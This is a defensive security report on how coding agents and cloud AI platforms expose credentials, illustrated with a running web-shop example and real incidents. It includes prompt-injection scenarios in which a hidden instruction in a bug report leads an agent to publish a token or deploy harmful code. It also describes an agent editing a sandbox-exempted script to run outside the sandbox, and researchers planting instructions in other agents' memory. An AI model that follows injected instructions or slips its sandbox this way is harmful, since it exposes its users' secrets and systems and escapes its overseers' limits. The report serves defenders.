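The table compares three widely used agents on a developer's computer. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen's account, both from mid-2026. The Cursor column follows Cursor's *Run Modes* and its *sandbox.json reference* from November. For Claude Code, the last three rows apply only after the user turns on the sandbox.

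| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On | On in the recommended mode, for commands that can work inside it |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all, including credential files | Nearly all | Files outside the project too, including the SSH folder |
| Files that commands can change | The project and temporary files | The project and temporary files | The project and temporary files |
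| Network | No sites until the user or a classifier approves one | Off | A built-in list of sites, including package registries and GitHub |

All three restrict changing files more than reading them. This suits a company mainly worried about an agent damaging the computer, and it keeps tools working, since compilers and package managers read files from many places. But it protects secrets poorly, because a thief only needs to read the files that contain them.

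The sandbox therefore relies mainly on the network boundary to prevent the theft of secrets. With the default settings, a Codex command can read an SSH key but can't send it anywhere. If the user turns on network access without restricting destinations, the command can send the key to any server. Even with the network off, a key that the agent prints goes to the model's provider.

Users can tighten the sandbox's limits on file access. In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter mode that requires approval before the agent reads files outside the project and hides private SSH keys from sandboxed commands. Claude Code and Codex have comparable settings. An organisation that wants such limits should enforce them centrally, because users may be able to loosen them. According to University of Vermont guidance, users can widen what Claude Code's sandbox reads, but can't override a central ban on its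 file-reading tool.

### What users switch off

All three products have a mode that runs commands with no sandbox and no approval prompts. The companies' documentation contains no figures on how many people use these modes, but some might do so to avoid frequent prompts. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a Windows sandbox, its Windows users could either approve nearly every command or give it full access.

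More often, perhaps, users exempt a single tool that doesn't work inside the sandbox. In its troubleshooting advice for Claude Code, Anthropic suggests exempting Docker. On a Mac, it also suggests exempting Git connections that use SSH keys, and the command-line tools of GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform (which sets up cloud servers) if their secure connections fail. An exempted tool runs with the user's full access and its stored credentials, and many of these tools have the logins a thief would most want.

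*Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software company makandra, suggests settings that improve on the default by blocking most of the home folder. But they also exempt every Git command and every command of the GitLab tool, so these commands can contact any server.

The web shop's failing test could lead to a similar exception. Claude Code's sandbox sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections, but most database software doesn't use it. The test would fail inside the sandbox even if the developer had allowed the database's address. The developer might exempt the test script, but Claude can edit the script because it is in the project folder, and then run the edited version outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests requiring approval for each run, which helps if the developer checks what has changed.

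Claude Code's sandbox has exceptions that are easy to miss. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. If the user has permanently approved that command, the approval also covers the retry, so no prompt appears. Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed by default if a component the sandbox needs is missing. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

### A deployment token in a sound sandbox

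Suppose the web shop's team avoids all these exceptions. They run the agent in a container with a copy of the project and a dummy database. The container can contact only the public site that hosts the team's code, and the container software has no flaws. The team also gives the agent a deployment token to publish finished work. The token grants write access to the shop's repository, and every change to the main branch goes live automatically.

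The agent then reads a stranger's bug report and follows a hidden instruction in it.

| What the instruction tells the agent to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the developer's SSH keys | Fails, because the container doesn't hold them |
| Send the token to the attacker's server | Fails, because the network rules block that server |
| Publish the token on the code-hosting site | Can succeed, because the site is permitted |
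| Add harmful code to the live shop | Succeeds, because the token allows it |

In the last case the agent sends the token only to the code-hosting site, as it would for any legitimate change, so a tool that scans outgoing traffic for stolen credentials would find nothing unusual. The site receives a valid request from a permitted machine. The harmful code then runs on the shop's server, which holds the real database password, so the attacker can reach customer records that were never in the container.

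Publishing the token works because the attacker can read the same site, as in the Noma Labs case. More precise network rules would solve part of the problem. GitHub says the firewall for its cloud agent accepts rules for a particular path on a site, so a team could allow some addresses on a site and block others. Cursor's rules cover only whole domains or network addresses, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't look inside encrypted requests by default. But even a perfect path rule would not stop the harmful deployment, because it goes to the shop's own repository, where the agent also sends its legitimate work.

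A token with fewer permissions would have stopped the attack. In Anthropic's cloud service, an agent can push code only to the branch it is working on, and the user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*. The hidden instruction could still put harmful code on that branch, but the code would go live only if someone merged it. Codex's cloud service removes a team's configured secrets before the agent starts work. The agent then couldn't deploy anything, so the team would need a separate job to publish changes after a review.

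### Secrets inside the boundary

A sandbox can't hide the files that the agent needs for its task, and those files often contain secrets by accident. *Deliberately exposed and out of scope* advises users to keep credentials out of the project folder and not to expect the sandbox to hide a settings file with production passwords there. The sandbox doesn't hide secrets in the repository's history either.

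Putting the whole agent in a container confines its file tools and MCP servers, but the agent still has to log in to its model provider, so the container probably holds that login as well. OpenAI warns that if someone runs Codex without its inner sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories, although its example container includes a firewall, which would limit where a thief could send stolen data.

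### Permitted sites that accept uploads or relay requests

A list of permitted sites usually starts with the sites an agent needs to install packages and fetch code. Cursor's default list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, several package registries, and domains used for cloud storage. One entry covers every address under googleapis.com, the domain of Google's cloud services, including a storage service where any customer can keep files. These sites are reputable, but they also let strangers store and share data. OpenAI notes that its own domain rules don't establish whether a permitted destination is trustworthy.

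GitHub's firewall for its cloud agent always allows connections to the GitHub hosts the agent needs and, by default, to common package registries. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and teams shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

A permitted server can also pass data on to one that the rules would have blocked. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security company AIR had found such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. At the time, Vercel had no fix, and AIR had found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. An organisation's own systems can be a weak point too, and a shared package service was involved in an OpenAI incident in July 2026.

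The safest list of permitted sites is therefore short and contains services that only the organisation can read. A private copy of the packages a project needs is better than the public registry, as long as the agent can't use the copy's server to reach anything else. OpenAI describes a middle course for its own staff, in which a central policy permits expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Someone can then decide whether to allow an unfamiliar site, but no approval request would appear in the web shop example, because the attacker used the one site on the list.

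### Files that outside programs trust

An agent that can't leave its sandbox can still write a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. A coding agent's job is to change code, which the developer will probably then run. If the web shop's developer lets the agent edit a build script in a container and then runs the script on the laptop, the script will have the developer's full rights.

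According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker Sandboxes runs the agent in a virtual machine, but by default the agent works directly on the project folder and its changes appear on the host immediately. The agent can change build scripts and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before a commit. Changes to hooks are easy to overlook because Git doesn't track them, so they don't show up in an ordinary code review.

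Fadilpašić reported in July 2026 that leading coding agents were vulnerable when a program outside the sandbox read what the agent had written (*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all protect some of the files that other programs are most likely to trust. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing Git hooks, VS Code settings, shell startup files in the project and most of its own settings. Codex makes the project's Git folder and its own settings folder read-only. Cursor protects similar files but leaves its folders for rules, skills and commands writable, so a hijacked agent might plant instructions there for a later session.

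No product can block writes to every file, because the agent would then be unable to edit build scripts or tests. Running the changed code inside the sandbox as well gives better protection. A team can also give the agent a separate copy of the project and bring back only reviewed changes, so that any altered hooks stay in the copy.

### What isolation adds to limits on credentials

Isolation is most useful for secrets that the agent doesn't need. Running the agent in a container without access to the developer's home folder protects every key in that folder, even forgotten ones, so nobody has to list them first. This works equally well against a tricked model and a compromised package, as long as neither can escape the container. Network rules can also reveal an attack. When GitHub's firewall blocks a connection, for instance, the agent's pull request shows reviewers the address and the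 command that tried to contact it.

But a sandbox only controls whether a request gets out. The service that receives the request controls what is allowed, and the token is equally valid whether the agent is doing its job or following a stranger's instructions. Blocking GitHub entirely would protect the web shop from the harmful deployment, but it would also prevent the agent from delivering its work. A token that can't change the live version prevents the deployment without blocking that work. If a credential must stay inside the sandbox, a team should assume that an attacker could use all its permissions at every permitted site, and remove any permission whose misuse would be unacceptable.

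## Cloud access that comes with the machine

Suppose the web shop's team moves its coding agent to a server rented from AWS without copying over the settings file, SSH keys or cloud keys. A secret scanner would find nothing on the new server's disk. The agent still has to save its test reports in the company's cloud file store, so the team gives the server itself permission to write there. AWS now supplies a working credential to programs on the server that request one, including a hijacked agent.

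### Roles and the metadata service

The server's permission comes from a cloud role, an identity that has permissions but no password or long-term key of its own. When a person, machine or program takes on the role, the provider issues a temporary credential. On AWS, each role has a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do, such as adding files to one folder, and a trust policy, which lists who can take it on. Google Cloud uses service accounts for much the same purpose.

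Machines mostly get these credentials in one of two ways. A machine inside the provider's cloud requests its role's credential from the metadata service, a local address that also provides information about the machine. A machine elsewhere can use identity federation. For a GitHub-hosted CI runner, for example, the cloud provider issues a credential in exchange for a statement about the job signed by GitHub.

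BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by a company that sells access-control software, explains the first method on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents:

1. The customer chooses a role when creating an agent.
2. AgentCore takes on the role and passes a temporary credential to the small virtual machine in which the agent runs.
3. The agent's software reads the credential from the metadata service and uses it to call other AWS services.

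The metadata service accepts requests from inside the machine without a password, which gives the whole machine ambient authority. On an ordinary cloud server, the service normally responds to programs under every account, so running the agent under a separate account doesn't keep it from using the service unless an administrator also blocks that account.

Like a stolen long-term key, the credential usually works on any other computer too, though only until it expires.

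### A package name that could expose a role

On 28 September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in the Python toolkit that AWS provides for AgentCore. Both affected a function that installs packages in Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents run code. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, explains that a specially written package name could run a command in the sandbox and use it to read the credential of the sandbox's role. The name might come from a user, text the agent had read, or the package list in a stranger's repository.

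An attacker needed a way to influence the package name, a vulnerable version of the toolkit, and a sandbox with a role. AWS makes the role optional for Code Interpreter, and a sandbox without one had no credential to steal. The attacker gained the permissions the customer had granted the role, not any default permissions.

BeyondTrust found that the virtual machine's isolation held. The attacker had no need to escape, because AWS had delivered the credential to the inside.

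AWS released its first fix for the function in April, but the BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found a way around it, according to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). AWS released a second fix, version 1.18.1, in July. The July notice, *CVE-2026-16796* (AWS, 2026), warns that an attacker might "execute arbitrary commands within the Code Interpreter sandbox" but doesn't mention credentials, so a customer could easily have concluded that the damage would end at the sandbox.

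AWS advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function. This advice is hard to follow with a coding agent, since choosing packages is part of its job. AWS's alternative is to check each package name against strict naming rules first.

BeyondTrust's other analysis describes an attack that doesn't rely on a software flaw. One AWS permission lets its holder run commands as administrator inside an agent's virtual machine and read the credential for the agent's role. The commands don't pass through the model, so its refusals and safety rules have no effect. The attack works only on agents that accept AWS identities for login, but AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission. An employee with few other permissions could use this one to gain all of the agent's permissions.

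### What AgentCore's default role allowed

Customers who let AWS choose the role had a bigger problem. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs got an AgentCore agent to reveal its role's credential with a single chat message. The attack required an agent that outsiders could message and a tool that could make web requests or run commands. What the attacker could do with the credential depended on the role's permissions.

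The default role covered all the AgentCore resources in the same account and region. With its credential, Zenity's researchers could:

- download the program files of every agent, including the source code
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public
- read other users' private conversations
- retrieve API keys for connected services
- change what other agents had stored in their long-term memory.

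The researchers planted instructions in other agents' memory that made those agents fetch directions from a researcher-controlled address before every answer. The stolen credential expires within hours, but the planted instructions stay until someone finds and deletes them.

Zenity told AWS about the metadata access on 25 December 2025 and about the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS moved AgentCore to a hardened version of the metadata service, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". The default role was just as broad when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve keys from AWS's secret store.

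An AWS spokesperson said the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That is a fair description of the metadata service, which works this way on every AWS server with a role, but it is a weak defence of the default role. A customer who accepts a default hasn't decided that a public chatbot should be able to read every other agent's conversations. AWS eventually removed that permission.

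Unit 42 found that AgentCore's starter toolkit also created broad roles automatically, with privileges across the whole AWS account. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, AWS's documentation now describes these roles as intended for development and testing. The new wording doesn't change the privileges of a role that a team created during a trial and kept for the live system, so teams that adopted AgentCore early should check what their existing roles allow.

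### Google's default account for Vertex AI

Google had made a similar choice in Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building and running AI systems. In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026), researchers deployed an agent with a tool they had written to reveal the agent's credential. A real attacker would therefore need to get harmful code into an agent, perhaps by offering a ready-made agent for developers to download.

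The credential belonged to a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can work in the customer's project. By default, this account could list and read every file in the project's cloud storage. If the web shop's team had run an agent in the project that held its customer backups, the agent could have read those backups too, whatever its task was.

Unit 42 also used the same credential to download some of Google's private software images, which form the core of the service, and to see the names of others. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the account from changing its production images, so an attacker could not have corrupted other customers' agents this way.

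Unit 42 also criticised the token's scopes, which set the Google services a token may be used with. The scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. However, the account also needs permission to access the data in those services, which Google doesn't grant by default. The scopes were therefore a weakness that could matter later, but they did not give the researchers access to anyone's email.

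In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default account's permissions. When XM Cyber, another security company, reported two related ways to take over such accounts in Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

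Both providers' replies leave much of the work to the customer. Better documentation will help teams already reviewing their permissions, but teams that have never heard of service agents are unlikely to look up what theirs can read.

### Giving each agent a small role of its own

A team should first ask whether the agent needs a role. BeyondTrust recommends creating Code Interpreter and AgentCore's browser sandbox without one if the work inside them doesn't use AWS services. AgentCore's main environment for running agents always requires a role, so the team has to limit that role's permissions.

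The web shop's agent only needs to add reports to one folder. If its role allows nothing else, a thief with the credential can fill the folder with false reports but can't read customer backups or call other agents.

Each agent also needs its own role. If the testing agent shares one with an agent that restores backups, an attacker who hijacks either gets the permissions of both. Cloud providers have started to make this separation easier. AWS offers a directory that gives every agent a distinct identity, and KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed further per-agent identities in December 2026. A distinct identity also makes it easier to see in the logs which agent did what, but it doesn't limit the agent's access until someone writes narrow permissions for it.

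Default roles can still grant too much access after a provider has trimmed them. BeyondTrust notes that customers often add permissions to AgentCore's default roles, and anyone who gets the credential gets those permissions too. Administrators should restrict who can assign roles to new agents. Otherwise, someone with few permissions could create an agent, give it a powerful role and read that role's credential from inside the agent.

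Hardening the metadata service stops many older attacks, but not an agent that can run commands. The hardened version, which AWS calls IMDSv2, requires a program to get a short-lived session token with a special kind of request before it can ask for anything else. An agent that can run commands can carry out both steps, whereas in the older attacks the attacker could only choose a web address for an application to fetch. BeyondTrust's researchers read role credentials from AgentCore with this protection in place.

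Blocking the agent's commands from reaching the metadata service is a stronger defense. On a server it manages, a team can run the agent in a container whose network rules deny access to the service's address, and have a separate program outside the container upload the reports. If nothing on the server needs the service, an administrator can turn it off. A customer of a hosted platform may have neither option, and would then have to rely on limiting the role's permissions.

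Logs can't be relied on to reveal this kind of theft. By default, AWS's audit log records the creation of AgentCore resources but not the calls an attacker would use to get a credential out of an existing one, so customers have to turn on logging for those calls. BeyondTrust warns that even with that logging on, an attacker who uses an agent's role can look like the agent doing its normal work.

### How a CI job proves what it is

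A runner outside the provider's cloud can't ask a metadata service for the company's role. Many teams used to solve this by saving a long-term AWS key in GitHub's settings. Identity federation removes the need for that key. Suppose the web shop's team wants a GitHub job to put new versions of the shop online:

1. An administrator registers GitHub in the AWS account as a trusted issuer of identity statements, creates a deployment role, and writes a trust rule that says which jobs can use it.
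2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for a statement. GitHub provides one only if the job's settings allow this.
3. GitHub writes down the repository, the branch and other details of the job, along with the intended recipient and an expiry time, and signs the statement with its private key.
4. The job sends the statement to AWS and names the role it wants.
5. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public key, confirms that the statement is current and addressed to AWS, and compares its contents with the trust rule.
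6. If everything matches, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role, which lasts an hour by default.

The job can't change the repository name in the statement without invalidating the signature. But the signature only shows that GitHub issued the statement. The trust rule determines whether the job should get the role, and if the rule is too broad, AWS will issue a valid credential to the wrong job. The group UNC6426 abused one company's link between GitHub and AWS to get into the company's cloud account.

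### What a trust rule lets in

The table compares three possible rules for the web shop's deployment role.

| Job that asks for the role | Rule: any of the company's repositories | Rule: the shop's repository | Rule: the shop's repository, main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, main branch | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Shop, a branch the agent is working on | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
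| Abandoned prototype, main branch | Admitted | Refused | Refused |
| A stranger's repository | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Under the first rule, anyone who can run a suitable job in any of the company's repositories, even the abandoned prototype, can deploy to the live shop. A rule that omitted the repository altogether would be far worse, because GitHub signs statements for everyone's jobs, so the rule would admit the stranger too. A loose pattern can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the company's GitHub account is called "webshop" and the rule accepts any account name that starts with those letters, a stranger can register "webshop-tools" and qualify.

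The second rule undermines a protection that the team may be relying on. The agent's token might let it change only its own working branch, so that a person has to review its work before it reaches customers. On GitHub, the files that define CI jobs are part of the repository. If the token allows the agent to edit those files, a hijacked agent could add a job to its branch. That job would get the deployment role under the second rule, before anyone had reviewed it, but not under the third.

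Even the third rule depends on how the team protects its main branch. If the agent can push there directly, it can qualify for the role without a review. Other jobs also run on the main branch, including those that GitHub starts when a stranger files an issue, so an agent that sorts issues could match the rule. The team should not let that agent's job request identity statements. The team can also tie the trust rule to a deployment environment, a GitHub setting that can require a person's approval before a job continues.

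AWS also can't identify which program inside an admitted job sent the statement. If the deployment job installs packages, a compromised package can request a statement and obtain the role just as the deployment script can. It is safer to install packages, run the agent and build the shop in a job that has no access to the role, then pass the finished files to a second job that only deploys them.

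## How one stolen credential opens an organisation

A GitHub token on the developer's laptop gives no direct access to the company's cloud account, but a thief who can use it to change the job that deploys the web shop can also get the deployment role and access to everything that role controls. To judge how much harm a stolen credential could do, a team has to trace all the further access it can lead to.

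### Blast radius as reachability

"Blast radius" can be defined exactly using a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a credential or a system, and an arrow runs from A to B if holding A lets someone obtain B. If H is the set of credentials on an agent host, its blast radius R(H) is H plus everything that can be reached from H by following arrows. It can be found by starting with H and repeatedly adding every point one arrow away from the set, until a round adds nothing new.

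Suppose the web shop developer's laptop holds two credentials, the database password and a GitHub token. The team knows of these arrows:

- The database password opens the customer database, where another program left a cloud key.
- The cloud key opens the company's file store.
- The GitHub token opens the shop's repository, and anyone who can change the repository can get the deployment role.
- The deployment role controls the live server, which holds the database password.

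The graph has eight points, and a thief with both credentials can reach all of them. The team considers two changes:

| Change | Points within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Take the database password off the laptop | 8 |
| Require a colleague's approval before a job gets the deployment role | 6 |
| Both | 2 |

Taking the password off the laptop puts the customer database five steps away from the laptop instead of one, which gives the team more chances to notice the thief. It doesn't shrink the blast radius, because the thief can still get the password from the live server. With both changes, the thief gets only the token and the repository.

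The number of points is a crude measure, because one might be a test server and another might hold every customer's records. It is probably more useful to list the few systems whose loss would be unacceptable and check whether any path leads to them.

Some steps need two things, such as a password and a second login factor. The team can draw such a step as an arrow with two tails, which counts only if the thief has both. Arrows the team doesn't know about are a bigger problem. About a third of the internal repositories GitGuardian examined contained a hardcoded secret, so a team that hasn't searched a repository should assume it contains a secret that opens another system.

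### From a developer's token to a whole cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 breach at an unnamed company that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. The attackers, whom Google calls UNC6426, went from one developer's GitHub token to full administrator rights in the company's AWS account in less than 72 hours.

The token came from the Nx compromise of August 2025. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx extension, which fetched a malicious update. Malware in the update posted the employee's token in a public GitHub repository. Later that day, an unknown group used the token to make requests to the company's GitHub account. UNC6426 began exploring the account two days after the infection. UNC6426 may have found the token in the public repository.

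UNC6426 then used a tool that extracts secrets from build systems to obtain the credentials of a service account (an account for programs rather than people). On the third day, the attackers used the service account to get a temporary AWS credential through the company's federation link between GitHub and AWS. The credential belonged to a deployment role that could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. They read stored files, deleted production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. They also renamed all the company's internal repositories and made them public.

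The company noticed the attackers three days after the infection and quickly removed them, but they had already done the damage. By comparison, intruders in another case in the same report went undetected for at least 18 months.

The table gives a control that would have removed each arrow, and what the attackers could still have reached by this route.

| Arrow | Control | Still within reach |
|---|---|---|
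| Infected editor → developer's GitHub token | Block install scripts, or run developer tools in a sandbox without the token | Nothing |
| GitHub token → the organisation's repositories | Limit the token to the repositories the developer needs | Code in those repositories |
| Repositories → build system's service account | Use a token that can't change build jobs, and require approval before a job receives secrets | Code, and any secrets written in it |
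| Service account → temporary AWS credential | Issue the deployment role only to reviewed jobs that the service account can't alter | Whatever the service account can do in GitHub |
| Deployment role → administrator role | Remove the permission to create roles or attach policies to them | Whatever the deployment role already allows |
| Administrator role → stored files and production machines | Put a perimeter around production, and require a second person to approve deletions | The rest of the AWS account |
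| GitHub credential → public repositories | Let only a few owners change who can see a repository | Private copies of the code |

Google recommends blocking install scripts, narrowing tokens' permissions, removing permanent permission to create roles, and using a perimeter that refuses requests from outside trusted networks. The controls on build jobs, the deployment role and repository visibility are inferences from the attackers' path.

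The last row starts from a GitHub credential because an AWS role gives no permissions on GitHub. The attackers probably used GitHub access they had held since before they entered AWS, although the public repositories look like the end of a single chain because Google lists them together with the damage in AWS. If the GitHub access did come first, fixing every AWS permission would still have left the company's private code exposed.

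Google also writes that a perimeter would have stopped the new administrator role from taking data or deleting machines. That is true only if the role can't change the perimeter, so somebody needs to control the perimeter from outside the account.

An early control would have prevented the most damage in this attack, but a later one works against more kinds of attack. Blocking install scripts, for example, would not have stopped an attacker who had phished a token from an employee. In the cloud incidents Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, attackers first got in through compromised software packages in only 3% of cases, compared with 21% for stolen credentials, 17% for phone-based deception and 12% for email phishing. Mandiant's clients aren't a random sample, but the variety of entry routes is a good reason to start with controls on the steps that many attack paths share, which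 in this company were the steps into and out of the deployment role.

### Roles that the attacker creates

The deployment role did not have administrator rights, but it could create a new role and attach any policy to it, which is nearly equivalent. A team that drew the graph from its list of existing roles would have missed this, because the administrator role used in the attack didn't exist yet. A safe graph has an arrow to full administrator rights from every identity that can both create roles and attach any policy to them.

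Teams usually grant this permission because their deployment software sets up new servers, which often need roles of their own. Google suggests granting the permission only when someone needs it, for a limited time or after a second person approves.

Google also suggests letting the deployment role update existing sets of resources but not create new ones. This doesn't prevent new roles if the deployment role still has permission to create them, because an update can add a role to an existing set. Teams that create roles often are better served by what AWS calls a permissions boundary, an upper limit on what a role can do whatever its other policies allow. Administrators can require one on every role that the deployment software creates. The deployment role must not be able to remove the boundary or create a role without it.

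Access that an attacker creates also keeps working after the stolen credential is revoked. If the company had revoked the developer's GitHub token on the third day, the new administrator role would still have worked. Responders therefore have to search for new roles, keys and accounts as well as revoke what was stolen. New administrator roles are easy to spot because build accounts should almost never create one, and Google notes that an alert for this would have fired immediately.

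### A cryptocurrency firm's customer accounts

Google attributes a 2025 attack on a cryptocurrency firm, with moderate confidence, to the North Korean state group UNC4899. The attack began when a developer downloaded an archive to a personal device for what looked like an open-source collaboration, then transferred it to a work computer. The developer opened it there in an AI-assisted code editor and eventually ran the malicious code inside, which gave the attackers control of the computer.

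The AI editor played a very small part. Google mentions it only as the program in which the developer worked with the archive, and doesn't describe a model running anything unprompted or helping the attackers afterwards. The same code would have run from an ordinary editor. A sandbox without the developer's logins would have helped whether an assistant ran the code at the developer's request or the developer ran it by hand.

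The attackers probably entered the firm's Google Cloud environment with credentials and logged-in sessions on the work computer. They reached an internal entry server by changing its multi-factor login setting. The server was supposed to require both a valid login and a second factor, but the login was enough because it also allowed the attackers to change the second requirement.

Next, the attackers altered the build system so that it exposed the tokens of its service accounts. They used one highly privileged token to get into a sensitive container and then into other systems. They found a database password in the environment variables of a program that managed customer accounts.

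The password gave the attackers control of customer accounts as well as access to customer data, because the database held the customers' login details and anyone who could change its records could take over the accounts. The attackers reset passwords and second factors for several high-value accounts and withdrew several million dollars.

Google recommends replacing fixed database passwords with short-lived tokens tied to a program's identity. The environment variables would then have held no password, but an attacker who controlled the program might still have been able to request one of these tokens. The firm could have made the theft harder by giving the customer-account program only the database permissions it needed and requiring a separate check for changes to a second factor. Google also recommends restricting direct file transfers between personal and work devices, and blocking containers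 that have broad rights over their host machine.

The UNC6426 and UNC4899 intrusions began very differently, but both went through an account that belonged to the build system. Build systems are a likely route for attackers because many developers can influence a build, and the system needs permission to change what runs in production.

### From a supplier's key to other developers

A path can also leave the organisation. On 29 October 2026, someone replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension with malicious copies in Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, follows Cursor's account of how this happened:

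1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it.
2. The key gave read-only access to storage that the two companies shared.
3. The stored records contained other credentials, which opened some of Cursor's internal services.
4. Data from those services included a credential that could change the cache from which the marketplace delivered extensions.
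5. The attacker put the malicious copies in the cache, under the genuine extension's identifier.

The first key gave a supplier read-only access to one storage location. Some of the records there were credentials, and a credential obtained later in the chain could write to a system that thousands of developers trusted. A list of permissions would have made the first key look harmless because it would have shown only what the key could do directly, leaving out the access that could be gained through the credentials it could read.

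The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours. They tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer remotely. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received one. Far fewer backdoors probably worked, because the malicious code contained errors and most Windows and macOS users ran the extension without the administrator rights it needed. Anthropic's own extension and Microsoft's marketplace were not affected.

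Every successful infection would have given the attacker whatever credentials that developer's machine held, and with them a new set of systems to reach. The key that Cursor gave Fireworks therefore put parts of other companies at risk, and their security teams had no way of knowing that the key existed.

Cursor deactivated the key, ended Fireworks' access to shared datasets, replaced exposed credentials and rebuilt the marketplace. Removing credentials from the shared records beforehand would have stopped the attacker at the second step. Signing each extension could have protected users even after the attacker reached the cache, if the editor had checked the signature and the signing key had been kept elsewhere. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the backdoor, so affected developers, like the company that UNC6426 attacked, have to look for what the attacker added and then replace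 their credentials.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On the same day, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An internal AI tool had a part in the theft, and people have drawn very different conclusions from that. Binance's initial report of 3 November is the main evidence. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story, gives this sequence:

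| Date | What happened | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| June | A developer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with | Not mentioned |
| September | A second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviews for a fake job | Not mentioned |
| 20 October | The attackers used the second engineer's computer to gain control of two wallet developers' systems | Used in this step |
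| 29 October | They used one wallet developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft | Not mentioned |

Binance caught the June infection and replaced the developer's computer and credentials. By then the attackers had learned which colleagues worked on the wallets, which presumably helped them choose later targets.

The first statement on 30 October in Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers ran a malicious script against the service that signs transactions for the wallets. Access to that service let them move the money without taking the keys. A separate approval for very large transfers, which no single developer's credentials could give, might have stopped the theft.

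Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer. Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the authorisations the attackers had obtained, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen.

The FBI and Binance attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. TraderTraitor is another name for UNC4899 (Stone, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*). If both attributions are right, the same group twice used a developer's computer to reach a cryptocurrency company's money.

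The AI tool's involvement on 20 October is reasonably well established, although the evidence comes from Binance. Its role is much less clear. Reuters doesn't identify it as a coding agent, or explain what access it had or whether the attackers could have reached the wallet developers without it.

The right defence depends on the tool's role in the attack. If it could run code on colleagues' computers, narrower permissions would have removed an important step in the attack. If it passed a harmful file or instruction from one employee to another, Binance needed better checks on what the tool passed along. If it only answered questions about who worked on what, the attackers might have found the same information in an internal directory.

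Several accounts go further than this evidence. Landymore (2026) blames vibe coding, letting AI write software with little checking, in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. The events Reuters reports could have happened without vibe coding. The June developer downloaded a tampered tool, and the September engineer fell for a fake employer. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but later in the same article that they used it when they took over the two developers' systems, nine days before the theft.

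Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, malicious files, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". This fits the published sequence of events well. The attackers may still have used AI to prepare the fake job, but by Segal's account they didn't need to.

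Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, seems to disagree. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents him as blaming AI for the breach, though the remark it quotes is more general, that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". This may well be true of hacking overall, but it doesn't identify anything AI did at Binance.

On 28 November, Binance's co-CEO Yi He said that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. The article doesn't connect those permissions to the theft. But when a company gives people and programs access to more data to make its new AI tools useful, it can enlarge the blast radius without any model misbehaving.

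### What agents change

Once an attacker has a valid token, the rest of the attack works the same way no matter how they got it. AWS would have issued UNC6426 the same temporary credential if the developer had typed the GitHub token into a phishing page.

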